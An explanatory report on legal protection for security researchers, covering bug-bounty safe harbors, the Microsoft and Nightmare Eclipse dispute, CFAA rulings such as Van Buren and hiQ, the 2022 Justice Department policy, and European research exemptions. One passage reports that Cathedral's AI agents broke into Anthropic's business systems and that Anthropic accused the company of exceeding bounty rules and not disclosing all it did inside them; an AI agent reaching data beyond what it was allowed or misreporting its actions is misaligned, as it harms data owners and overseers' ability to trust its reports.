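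In guidance published with the standard, HackerOne recommended that protection start when the research does, rather than when the researcher submits a report and accepts the terms. Finisterre would have benefited from that rule. The guidance also advised companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterward because of a disagreement. The short statement that companies adopt does not include these principles, so a researcher might have trouble enforcing them.

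The 2026 revision kept those principles but changed how companies join. HackerOne now applies the Gold Standard to every new program unless the company asks to opt out. It also offers a separate safe harbor for research on how AI models behave. Companies with older programs can still use their own wording, and policies still differ on points that matter in a dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, runs its bounty program through HackerOne but published its own terms in May 2026. In them, it promises not to take legal action, but it doesn't declare the research authorized or waive conflicting terms of service.

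| Policy | Declares research authorized | Legal action over bypassing locks | Conflicting terms of service | Who decides whether research was in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Covered by a general promise of no legal action | Waived | Not specified |
| GitHub | Yes, naming the CFAA and DMCA | DMCA claims waived | Waived for research under the program | GitHub, for violations of its rules |
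| HackerOne Gold Standard | Yes | No action over applications in scope | Waived | Not specified; guidance recommends mutual agreement |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No | Covered by a general promise of no legal action | No waiver | Anthropic |

### Why companies set limits

Companies have good reasons to limit what they authorize. A researcher who copies a customer database to prove that a flaw exists has created a second copy that someone could steal, and the customers never agreed to it. Anthropic's rules prohibit keeping any data and require researchers to report data they see by accident.

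Extortion is another concern, because a flaw is valuable to criminals and its finder can threaten to release it. Under Anthropic's rules, researchers may accept a bounty but may not make payment a condition of reporting the flaw. Researchers and companies can still disagree about tone, especially when a frustrated researcher sets a deadline and mentions money in the same message.

Companies also need time to write and test a fix, and customers need time to install it. But a company that controls the timing has less reason to hurry, as McDanel found when Tornado left its flaw in place for months. Anthropic's bounty rules ask researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have the company's written confirmation, and set no deadline for giving it. Yet *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, starting in 2027, Anthropic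 will allow only 30 days when it discloses serious flaws in others' software, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The same reasoning supports a deadline for flaws in Anthropic's own systems.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

The researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who was in a dispute with Microsoft, had stopped cooperating altogether. Between early April and mid-May 2026, the researcher published working attack code for six Windows flaws without coordinating with the company. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, attackers exploited three of the flaws, and the other three were still unpatched when Microsoft responded.

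On May 27 Microsoft (2026) called the publication of such attack code "never justifiable". It said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep "bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity", referring to attackers who look for flaws like these. Microsoft named no defendant and cited no law, but researchers had reason to read the sentence as a threat, because a person who publishes attack code could be said to enable the people who use it.

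The researcher blamed Microsoft for the breakdown and said the company had revoked the account they used to report flaws, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, where the researcher had posted the code. A promise not to sue would not have prevented this, because a company can disable an account without going to court.

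The researcher's language made them harder to defend. Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site, quoted a post that promised a release on July 14 and told Microsoft "your bones are shattered that day". The site noted that such threats tend to attract the police, but also said Microsoft's opposition to uncoordinated disclosure was defensible only when the company acted in good faith.

Microsoft softened its position on June 1, saying it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. It said it would still work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and maliciously caused real harm to customers. Microsoft acknowledged that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short", but did not answer Nightmare Eclipse's specific allegations. It also dropped the phrase "responsible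 disclosure", which implies that anyone who publishes without permission is irresponsible.

Microsoft's June statement was broader than most safe harbors in that it covered publishing and did not make coordination a condition. But it gave researchers less certain protection, because Microsoft described its intentions without authorizing any testing or waiving any claim, and researchers could not be sure which publications it would consider malicious.

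IBM's policy would not have protected Nightmare Eclipse, who gave the vendor no time to fix the flaws before publishing. But the researcher may not have needed authorization to find them, because looking for flaws in a copy of Windows on one's own computer generally does not violate the CFAA. Any case would probably have had to rely on the publication of the code, as in the prosecution of McDanel, which the government later disowned. But working attack code is more dangerous than McDanel's warning email, and attackers used some of the code Nightmare Eclipse published.

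The publicity may have sped up repairs somewhat. Microsoft's June updates fixed one of the three remaining flaws and apparently a second, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). Microsoft might have fixed them just as quickly after a private report, which would have exposed its customers to less risk in the meantime.

An analysis in Lawfare, a national security publication, argues that references to criminal investigators discourage the researchers a company most needs. Someone who finds a flaw and stops to consult a lawyer delays the repair, while criminals keep working. The delay does more harm as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. The argument is persuasive about researchers who want to cooperate, but less so about someone who has already decided to publish attack code.

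### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, used a company's bounty program. In October 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administrative and sales work, and reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages about advanced models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Washington Post* report (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

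Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customer contact details and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. A spokesperson said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

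Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about whether Cathedral's work was legitimate research. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, failing to disclose all it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practices for security research (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

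Anthropic's May rules help explain the disagreement. They bar researchers from exploiting a flaw further than needed to prove it exists, and from intentionally reading any communications or data. Cathedral's "absolute minimum" is a different standard. A tester might consider it necessary to open a few records to show how serious a flaw is, while the rules would require them to stop as soon as they were able to open the records. Neither 凤凰网 nor Chowdhary specifies which rule Anthropic believes Cathedral broke.

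Cathedral had commercial reasons to produce a striking result. It sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. Anthropic's rules require that testing be done for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic, and a company seeking publicity might struggle to prove that this was its only purpose. But Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion look minor. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the *Washington Post*'s invitation and concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

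Under the May rules, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher made a good-faith effort to comply and so qualifies for its promise not to sue. It would be judging a dispute to which it was a party. Under HackerOne's guidance, both sides would first try to agree and then turn to accepted research practices, though that might not settle a case where the company's rules are stricter than the practices the researcher cites.

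The software suppliers could also have legal claims. Anthropic's rules allow it to pay $100 for reports about flaws that other companies must fix, but Anthropic can't authorize anyone to enter a supplier's computers. If the agents entered systems that the suppliers operated, Cathedral would have needed the suppliers' permission as well, even if it had followed all of Anthropic's rules. Cathedral notified the suppliers and did not name them publicly, which reduced the risk to their other customers.

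## The Supreme Court and the Justice Department narrow the hacking law

A company's promise not to sue covers only its own systems and does not change the CFAA. In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed that law, and in May 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Researchers now have less to fear from federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue those who break their terms of service, and state and local governments have used other laws against people who revealed leaks.

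### The license plate search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of violating the CFAA by exceeding his authorized access, and the Eleventh Circuit, which already read the law broadly, upheld the conviction.

The Supreme Court argument centered on the word "so" in the CFAA's definition of that offense, which includes the phrase "is not entitled so to obtain". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) sets out the two readings. Van Buren took "so" to mean by the method just described, using a computer. On his reading, an officer who may look up license plates on the computer is entitled to that information, whatever the reason for the search. The government took "so" to mean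 in that particular manner or circumstance. On that reading, the department's rule limited what Van Buren was entitled to obtain, and a website's terms of service could limit its users in the same way.

The Court ruled six to three for Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, objected that the government's reading would cover any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain information, even a limit set by a private agreement. The majority instead asked whether the person had access to the part of the computer that held the information, which Barrett called "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". Someone with access to Folder Y but not Folder X does not violate the CFAA by taking a file from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, but may violate it by taking one from Folder X.

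The test works the same way for outsiders, who have no permission to enter a system, and insiders, who may enter only parts of it. According to SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court, Barrett preferred this reading partly for its consistency. Under the government's version, limits on a person's purpose for using a system would have applied only to insiders.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He argued that whether someone is entitled to do something depends on the circumstances. Someone allowed onto land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently. His argument fairly describes how people usually talk about permission, but it would have let the rules of employers and websites determine what counted as a federal crime, which the Ninth Circuit had refused to accept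 in Nosal's case.

The decision ended the disagreement among the appeals courts, so the same reading of the law now applies to researchers in Houston and San Francisco. It also made the law on civil suits less certain, because the Court described the harm a plaintiff must show as technological, such as corrupted files.

### Which gates count

In footnote 8, the majority left open the large question of whether a gate must be technological or may also come from "limits contained in contracts or policies". Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, found this puzzling because the Court had just refused to treat a workplace policy as a closed gate. Kerr, a law professor whose brief the footnote cites, favors a test based on authentication, a check such as a password that establishes who the user is. The next footnote also points toward that test. According to EFF, Kerr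 suggested that the majority may have needed footnote 8 to keep six votes.

The Congressional Research Service describes three ways to read it. A contract might close a gate if it bans people from a folder altogether, rather than limiting why they may open it. Written rules might instead help a court interpret a technical barrier, such as a password that a company allows people to share. Or the Court may have wanted to leave room for earlier rulings that a company can withdraw permission by letter.

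Suppose a researcher opens a free account on a photo-sharing site whose terms forbid security testing. Their position under the CFAA depends on what they do next:

- They send odd input through their own account and see only their own data. This breaks the terms, but a rule about the purpose of a visit does not close a gate. If the test knocks the server offline, the CFAA's separate damage provisions could still apply.
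- They open a folder that the terms put off limits but no lock protects. Footnote 8 leaves this undecided.
- They change a number in a web address, and a stranger's private photos appear. The site uses accounts to keep people's files apart, so a court could find that the researcher got past a gate, even a broken one.
- The company closes the account and sends a letter telling them to stay away, and they open another account. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook users' data, liable for continuing after such a letter.

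The test is harder to apply to prompts sent to an AI model, which has no obvious folders for a user to enter.

### Fake accounts in Sandvig v. Barr

A trial court had already considered a case brought by researchers who planned to break terms of service. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job openings, label each one as fake, and compare the rankings. The sites' terms prohibited false information or fake accounts. In 2016 they and others sued the government, arguing that the CFAA violated the First Amendment if it made this research a crime.

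The government replied that the researchers faced no credible threat of prosecution, much as it had in Felten's case, but this time the argument failed. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section did not expect such a prosecution but testified that one was not impossible. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that nonbinding policies and statements did not remove a reasonable fear of prosecution.

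Bates then decided the case on the wording of the CFAA, without deciding the First Amendment question. He concluded that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass one, because they would log in with passwords they had created themselves and pay any fees. Bates rejected the government's argument that a homepage notice making further access conditional on even one term could create a barrier that the CFAA protects. Terms of service are long, change often and go largely unread, so they give people poor warning that something is a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Courts also resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

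Bates did not decide whether it would be a crime for Wilson to again use borrowed business information to verify an account, as he had once done on another job site. Bates also noted that breaking terms of service could still have civil consequences. Because the planned research was legal, he dismissed the case as moot. In the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the researchers' lawyers called the ruling a victory but "just one judge's opinion".

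### hiQ wins on hacking law and loses on contract

hiQ Labs used automated software to collect data from public LinkedIn profiles, a practice known as scraping, and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn was developing a competing product. In May 2017 it sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter that cited the CFAA and the DMCA, and hiQ sued for the right to continue. Judge Edward Chen ordered LinkedIn not to block hiQ from public profiles while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit upheld his order in 2019, and the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after Van Buren.

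The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). It reasoned that the gates described in *Van Buren* exist only on computers that require permission, so a person who visits a public web page after receiving a letter is probably not accessing it without authorization. Power Ventures had lost because it collected data that was behind Facebook's passwords. The court did not finally decide the point, because at this early stage hiQ had to raise only "serious questions" about the law. The AT&T page in Auernheimer's case would still be hard to classify, because it required no password but returned an email address only to someone who supplied a valid SIM card number.

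LinkedIn also claimed breach of contract. When hiQ ran advertising and signed up for subscriptions, it accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping and false identities. hiQ had told contractors to create fake accounts to check people's details while logged in. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), Chen, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that hiQ had broken both rules.

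Chen ruled for LinkedIn only on the fake accounts. LinkedIn might have known about the scraping since 2014, and its employees had attended hiQ's conferences, so a jury could find that it had given up its right to object. But there was no evidence that LinkedIn had known about the fake accounts. It did not have to prove that the accounts caused harm, because a court can award a token sum for a breach of contract.

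The case ended in December 2022. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and agreed to delete its software and data. It also conceded that LinkedIn could establish civil liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. This concession is hard to reconcile with Bates's view that a fake account with its own password does not bypass a gate. But the law firm ZwillGen points out that it sets no precedent because it was an agreement between the parties.

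Eric Goldman pointed out in a comment on his blog's *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022) that LinkedIn needed to win only one of its claims, so hiQ had to defeat them all. Security researchers are in the same position as hiQ. Van Buren may protect them from prison for breaking a website's terms, but the company can still sue for breach of contract and ask a court to bar further testing. A researcher who causes no loss would probably owe far less than hiQ, which had built a business on LinkedIn's data. Chen's ruling suggests a defense for researchers whose work a company has knowingly tolerated for years.

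### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that, for the first time, it was directing prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Under section *9-48.000* of the department's manual, federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that a person did, and intended to do, such research. The department credits its definition of good-faith research to the Register of Copyrights' October 2021 recommendation on the security research exemption, but the policy is broader. It does not require researchers to own the device or have permission to test it, and it mentions online services, so it can protect someone who tests a company's server without permission.

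People who look for flaws to extort the owner do not qualify, even if they call their work research. A researcher who threatens to publish a flaw unless the company pays would have difficulty claiming good faith, but reporting a flaw and asking whether the company pays bounties is very different from extortion.

Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. Before going against its written recommendation, they may have to inform the Deputy Attorney General's office. If the section advises against charging someone with exceeding authorized access, they need that office's approval to bring the charge.

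For federal prosecutors, the policy also settles much of what footnote 8 left open. They may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service available to the public, but they may charge someone who uses their own account to get into another person's. They also treat permission as withdrawn once a person has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter. Even a technical barrier that failed can help show that the person knew the information was off limits. The instruction on good-faith research could still protect a researcher who received such a letter or got past such a barrier.

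A researcher cannot enforce the Justice Department's policy in court. If a prosecutor ignored it, a judge would have no duty to dismiss the charges. The policy also deals mainly with charging decisions, so agents could still investigate a researcher and seize equipment while they worked out whether the research was in good faith.

The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022, though the department had moved the original announcement to its archive. A future attorney general could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

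### Missouri and Columbus

The charging policy binds only federal prosecutors. States have their own hacking laws, and companies and cities can bring civil suits.

In October 2021, before the policy existed, Josh Renaud of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri education department website where the public could look up teachers' credentials exposed the teachers' Social Security numbers. The numbers were in the pages' source code, which any browser can display. The newspaper told the department and delayed its story until the department had removed the pages. Governor Mike Parson nevertheless called Renaud a hacker and sought a criminal investigation. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022.

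Under the reasoning in Van Buren and hiQ, Renaud had not bypassed a barrier to access, because the state's server sent the numbers to anyone who opened the page. But those cases concern a federal law, and Missouri has its own law against computer tampering. The federal policy would not have stopped the state's investigation either.

Columbus, Ohio, relied on civil law in 2024 when it sued Connor Goodwolf (legal name David Leroy Ross Jr.). The ransomware gang Rhysida had attacked the city in July and released about 45% of the data it claimed to have stolen. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *City sues security researcher after revelations about ransomware attack* recounts that the mayor said the data was "encrypted or corrupted". Goodwolf showed that it was intact and included names from domestic violence cases.

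On August 29 the city asked a county court to stop Ross from accessing, downloading and sharing the stolen data, according to WYSU's *Columbus seeks restraining order to block cybersecurity expert from releasing data hack* (2024). It obtained a temporary order the same day. Dark Reading's *City of Columbus Drops Case on Cyberattack Whistleblower* describes it as an order to stop discussing the leak, but the Columbus City Attorney's Office maintains in *City Attorney Zach Klein Announces Agreement to Resolve Cyber Intrusion Lawsuit* (2024) that Ross could always describe the intrusion and the kinds of data involved, including to journalists. In early October the city notified 500,000 people about the theft, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

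Ross, who represented himself, settled later that month. Under the Franklin County Court of Common Pleas' *Agreed Permanent Injunction* (2024), the city gave up its claims for good and each side paid its own costs. Ross may not share stolen data that contains personal identifiers such as Social Security numbers, or anything from the city's prosecution and crime databases. He may release other data only if the city agrees in writing that it is a public record. He may give files to designated police officers and the city's lawyers.

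The city alleged that Ross had revealed personal information about individuals, and it had good reason to keep victims' details from spreading further. But the gang had already put the files online, and Ross had corrected a false assurance given to the people whose data was in them. The CFAA policy could not have helped him, because the city was suing him over his use of the data, not prosecuting him for entering its computers.

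### Whether Congress should write the policy into law

Congress could make the policy a defense that courts must apply, so that researchers could rely on it even if the department changed its position. Bates made a similar point in Sandvig when he refused to treat officials' assurances as a substitute for legal protection. Congress could also extend the defense to civil suits, where the department's policy does not bind companies. And it could answer the question in footnote 8 by specifying whether a person must bypass a technological barrier to violate the CFAA, an option the Congressional Research Service raised in 2021.

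One argument against a statutory defense is that criminals would use it too. An intruder caught before selling any data could claim to have been testing the system. Some intruders might escape conviction if prosecutors had to disprove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but if defendants had to prove good faith, honest researchers might still have to stand trial. Companies could also object that the defense would encourage strangers to test live systems holding customers' data.

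A defense written into the CFAA would also be hard to word. A prosecutor can apply phrases in the policy's definition, such as "solely" and "any harm", with common sense, but in a civil suit a company's lawyers could argue over each one. The permanent exceptions Congress wrote into Section 1201 in 1998 proved too narrow for much security research, while the Copyright Office has been able to revise its temporary exemption. A narrow defense in the CFAA could also hurt researchers if judges inferred that any testing outside its terms was illegal.

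The case for legislation is strongest for civil suits, because federal prosecutors already have instructions not to prosecute good-faith researchers, but those instructions don't apply to companies. A defense limited to the CFAA would not stop claims for breach of contract, however. It also would not have prevented Missouri from investigating Renaud under state law, or Columbus from suing Ross for negligence and invasion of privacy.

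## Prosecutions and legal protections outside the United States

Security researchers in Europe face many of the same legal risks as those in the United States, and European police and courts have treated some people who reported flaws as hackers. But several European countries have added an exemption for security research to their criminal law, which the US Congress has not done. Belgium's exemption took effect in 2023 and Portugal's in April 2026. The German and British governments have said they want something similar.

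### Modern Solution's password

Modern Solution, a company in Gladbeck, sold software that let small online shops offer their goods on large German marketplaces. In 2021 a freelance programmer was looking into a problem with the software for one of the company's customers. The program logged in to a database on Modern Solution's servers, and the programmer found the password unencrypted in the program file. Every customer's copy contained the same password, which gave access to the records of about 700,000 shoppers. According to Scherschel's *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, anyone could download the program at the time.

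According to *Research Threats*, the programmer told Modern Solution about the flaw, but the company denied that it existed. He then went public with the help of a blogger who covered online retail. Modern Solution fixed the flaw and reported both men to the authorities. The case against the blogger went no further, but police searched the programmer's home that autumn and took all his work equipment. He waited nearly a year and a half to get his computer and hard drives back.

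Section 202a of the German criminal code sets a sentence of up to three years in prison for anyone who, without authorization, overcomes a security measure to reach data that is not meant for them and is "specially secured". In June 2023, the local court in Jülich refused to try a programmer under this section because it thought a password left in plain text had not effectively protected the data. A month later, the regional court in Aachen ordered a trial, holding that a password was enough security and that he could have retrieved the data only by decompiling the program.

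At the trial in January 2024, the programmer said he had opened the file in a text editor and read the password. Police had found evidence of decompiling on his computers, but it dated from after the alleged offense. The judge decided that the method did not matter, because it was enough that the protection was "not easy for everyone" to get around, and fined him 3,000 euros.

The Aachen court rejected his appeal that November, reasoning that the password was neither easy to guess nor publicly known. It said he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he saw strangers' data. Instead, he had taken screenshots, which researchers normally consider evidence for a report. A higher court in Cologne found no legal error in July 2025. On September 15, the Federal Constitutional Court declined without explanation to hear the case, leaving the conviction final.

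The programmer logged in to another company's server with a password that nobody had given him for that purpose, so an American court might also have found that he had bypassed an access restriction. But if any password counts as special security, however badly a company hides it, that requirement does little to limit the offense. According to Scherschel's *Modern Solution*, the company had told police that he wanted to harm it because he was working on a competing product, but the courts' reasoning would have applied equally to someone with no such interest.

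### The FreeHour students

In October 2022, four computer science students in Malta examined FreeHour, a timetable app, and found that outsiders could alter it. The Malta Independent (2025) reported that one of them, Giorgio Grigolo, made a change that alerted the company to the flaw, took a screenshot and restored the original. Stanford students had tested Fizz in much the same way a year earlier. The Malta group emailed FreeHour's founder, offered 90 days to fix the flaw and asked whether they might receive a bounty.

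FreeHour went to the police, who searched the homes of three of the students, strip-searched them and seized their computers. They questioned the fourth, Luke Collins, when he came home from England for Christmas. The company later said its lawyers had advised it to report a potential threat because the email mentioned payment and a deadline and the students had changed the app. A firm that has never received a vulnerability report could mistake such an email for extortion. But 90 days is a normal deadline. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Germany's computing society, gives 45 to 90 days as the usual international range for fixing software.

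More than two years later, in March 2025, prosecutors charged Grigolo, Michael Debono and Luke Bjorn Scerri with unauthorized access, and Grigolo also with altering the app. They charged a lecturer, Mark Joseph Vella, as an accomplice. Vella had proofread the email, according to The Malta Independent's *Cabinet recommends presidential pardon for students, lecturer charged with hacking* (2025). MaltaToday's *Lecturer and three students charged with hacking Malta's largest student app* notes that prosecutors did not charge Collins.

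All four pleaded not guilty. Within days, the cabinet recommended a presidential pardon, acknowledging that Malta had had no legal framework for ethical hacking at the time (MaltaToday's *Cabinet recommends pardon for students and lecturer charged with hacking*). The Maltese Herald's *Presidential pardon granted to students and lecturer in FreeHour hacking case* (2025) reported that the president granted it that summer and the criminal proceedings ended. The pardon helped only the people it named. The opposition Nationalist Party wanted the law itself amended, while the government's digital agency had drafted a policy to protect ethical hackers, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Drop the charges*.

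### Newag's trains

The Polish case involves civil claims by a manufacturer. SPS Mieczkowski, a repair company, could not restart trains made by Newag after servicing them, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. The group reported that Newag's software disabled trains under conditions such as being at a competitor's workshop, containing a replaced part or standing idle for a long time. One train had a trigger set for November 21, 2021.

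Dragon Sector presented its findings at a hacker congress in Germany in December 2023. Newag denied them all and called them slander by a competitor. It said SPS was trying to escape penalties of up to $500,000 for failing to finish the work. In June 2024 Newag sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in September it sued again, for defamation and unfair competition. Both cases were still running in May 2025, according to *Research Threats*. The Polish civic group Watchdog classified them as SLAPPs, lawsuits intended to discourage people from speaking on public matters.

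Petersen and colleagues consider Poland's exemption the most liberal in Europe. The country's criminal code excuses people who act solely to secure a system. Dragon Sector still had to defend two lawsuits, because an exemption from criminal liability does not stop a manufacturer from suing over copied code or a damaged reputation.

### What Belgium and Portugal allow

Belgium's exemption took effect on February 15, 2023, under rules described in the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities*. A new law replaced it on October 18, 2024, and kept its four main conditions, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). A researcher may test systems located in Belgium without asking the company, even if it has no disclosure policy. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the government agency that receives the reports, sets out what the researcher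 must do in return:

- Act without fraud or intent to harm, and don't try to sell the findings to the company or anyone else unless it agreed to a reward beforehand.
- Send a short notice to the company and the Centre within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, and a full technical report to both within 72 hours.
- Do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report the flaw.
- Publish nothing that identifies the company or the flaw without the Centre's agreement.

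The deadlines start once the researcher has had some time to check the flaw and should reasonably have recognized it. Anyone who misses them loses the protection. Researchers must also get written agreement from some bodies before testing their systems. These include the police, the military, the courts, the intelligence services and the most sensitive nuclear sites.

Depending on the circumstances, a proportionate test may include entering a system, copying or changing data, and intercepting communications. The Centre lists malware, phishing, deleting data and guessing passwords by brute force as examples of probably disproportionate methods. If a small demonstration proves the flaw, the researcher must not go further.

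The publication rule gives the state considerable control over what researchers can say, but it has a time limit. According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure*, a researcher may treat publication as approved if the Centre has not refused within 90 days of a formal request. IBM's disclosure policy has no such deadline. However, the Centre cannot guarantee immunity, because the judicial authorities have the final say on whether someone met the conditions.

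Portugal's exemption, published in December 2025 in Decree-Law 125/2025, came into force on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods, and report them immediately to the system's owner, whoever is responsible for the data, and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not disrupt systems or damage or alter data.

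Portugal's limit on financial gain may affect people who test security for a living. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a ban on acting for economic advantage, while HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* describes a ban on "improper" financial gain, which would leave more room for a salary or an advertised bounty. Researchers must also comply with data protection law, which could be difficult if a website flaw shows them other people's records.

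### Reform plans in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany came close to a reform in 2024. The justice ministry's draft *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024) would have added a paragraph to Section 202a of the Criminal Code. Access would no longer be "unauthorized" if it was necessary to find a security flaw and the person intended to find the flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The draft set no deadline or fixed procedure for reporting, but planning only to post the flaw on a personal website would not have been enough. It covered hobbyists and companies as well as academics, and extended the same protection to intercepting and altering data.

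The government fell before the Bundestag passed the draft. The next coalition promised "legal certainty" for security research, and the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, urged it to act. Heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reported that the justice ministry said it was examining how to do so but offered no timeline. According to *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026), the promise was still a vague declaration of intent in late August 2026.

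The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to try to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. Good motives are no defense. The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition that includes security companies, has lobbied for years for a public interest defense. It wants courts to consider the balance of harm and benefit, whether the act was proportionate, and the person's intent and competence. The government announced a review of the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who report flaws and observe certain safeguards. Researchers cannot use such a defense until Parliament enacts it.

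### How the designs compare

| Rule | Vendor's consent | Who must be told, and when | What a researcher may access | Civil claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, in force | Not needed, except for listed public bodies and nuclear sites | Company and national agency, within 24 and 72 hours | Whatever is necessary and proportionate to prove the flaw | Agency says protection extends to civil law; limits uncertain |
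| Portugal, in force | Not needed | Owner, data holder and national authority, immediately | What is proportionate, without altering data or breaching data protection law | Exemption concerns punishment |
| Germany, 2024 draft, never enacted | Not needed | Operator, manufacturer or BSI; no deadline | Whatever is necessary to find the flaw | Not barred |
| United Kingdom, 1990 Act without a new defense | Needed | Reporting gives no immunity | Only what the researcher is authorized to access | Not barred |

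None of the three exemptions requires the vendor's consent, which can be very hard to get. Petersen and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the product managers contacted never replied to an offer of testing, and only about 13% of those asked allowed it without restrictive conditions. A product may also contain components from many suppliers, and each might have to consent.

In the FreeHour case, Grigolo altered the app and then reversed the change. Belgian law might have allowed this, but Portugal's rule would have prohibited it despite the reversal. The students' question about a bounty could have caused trouble in either country. In the Modern Solution case, the German programmer would have lost Belgium's protection by going public through a blogger without the agency's agreement. Germany's draft exemption might not have protected him either, because it required an intention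 to find a security flaw, and he insisted that he had opened the database to find an ordinary bug.

These laws are weakest in protecting researchers from civil liability. The Belgian agency describes its protection as covering both criminal and civil law, but the offenses it lists are criminal. *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, also describes protection from prosecution. The clearest civil protection covers professionals who pass on confidential information needed for a report. It is less clear whether the law would protect researchers from a copyright claim like Newag's. German copyright law permits decompiling only to make programs work together, much like Section 1201(f) in the United States, and the 2024 draft did not change that rule.

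The Belgian and Portuguese exemptions are law, unlike the United States charging policy, so a defendant can rely on them in court even if a prosecutor disagrees.

### Objections from police and industry

When members of the House of Lords proposed a defense in late 2024, the British science minister, Patrick Vallance, argued that it could give cybercriminals a loophole. In response to a similar worry, the German draft noted that courts infer intent from objective facts, so a defendant could not escape liability just by claiming to have meant well. Belgium's reporting deadlines make intent easier to check, since an intruder caught after weeks inside a network without filing a report would have little chance of qualifying for protection. The agency also advises researchers to keep logs and, where possible, to label their traffic so that the company can identify them.

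In June 2024, German interior ministers had discussed computer crime from the police's point of view, including whether sentences for attacks on critical infrastructure were too low. The draft law therefore paired the exemption for researchers with sentences of up to five years for especially serious cases. This suggests that governments can use the same law to protect researchers and punish dangerous intrusions more severely.

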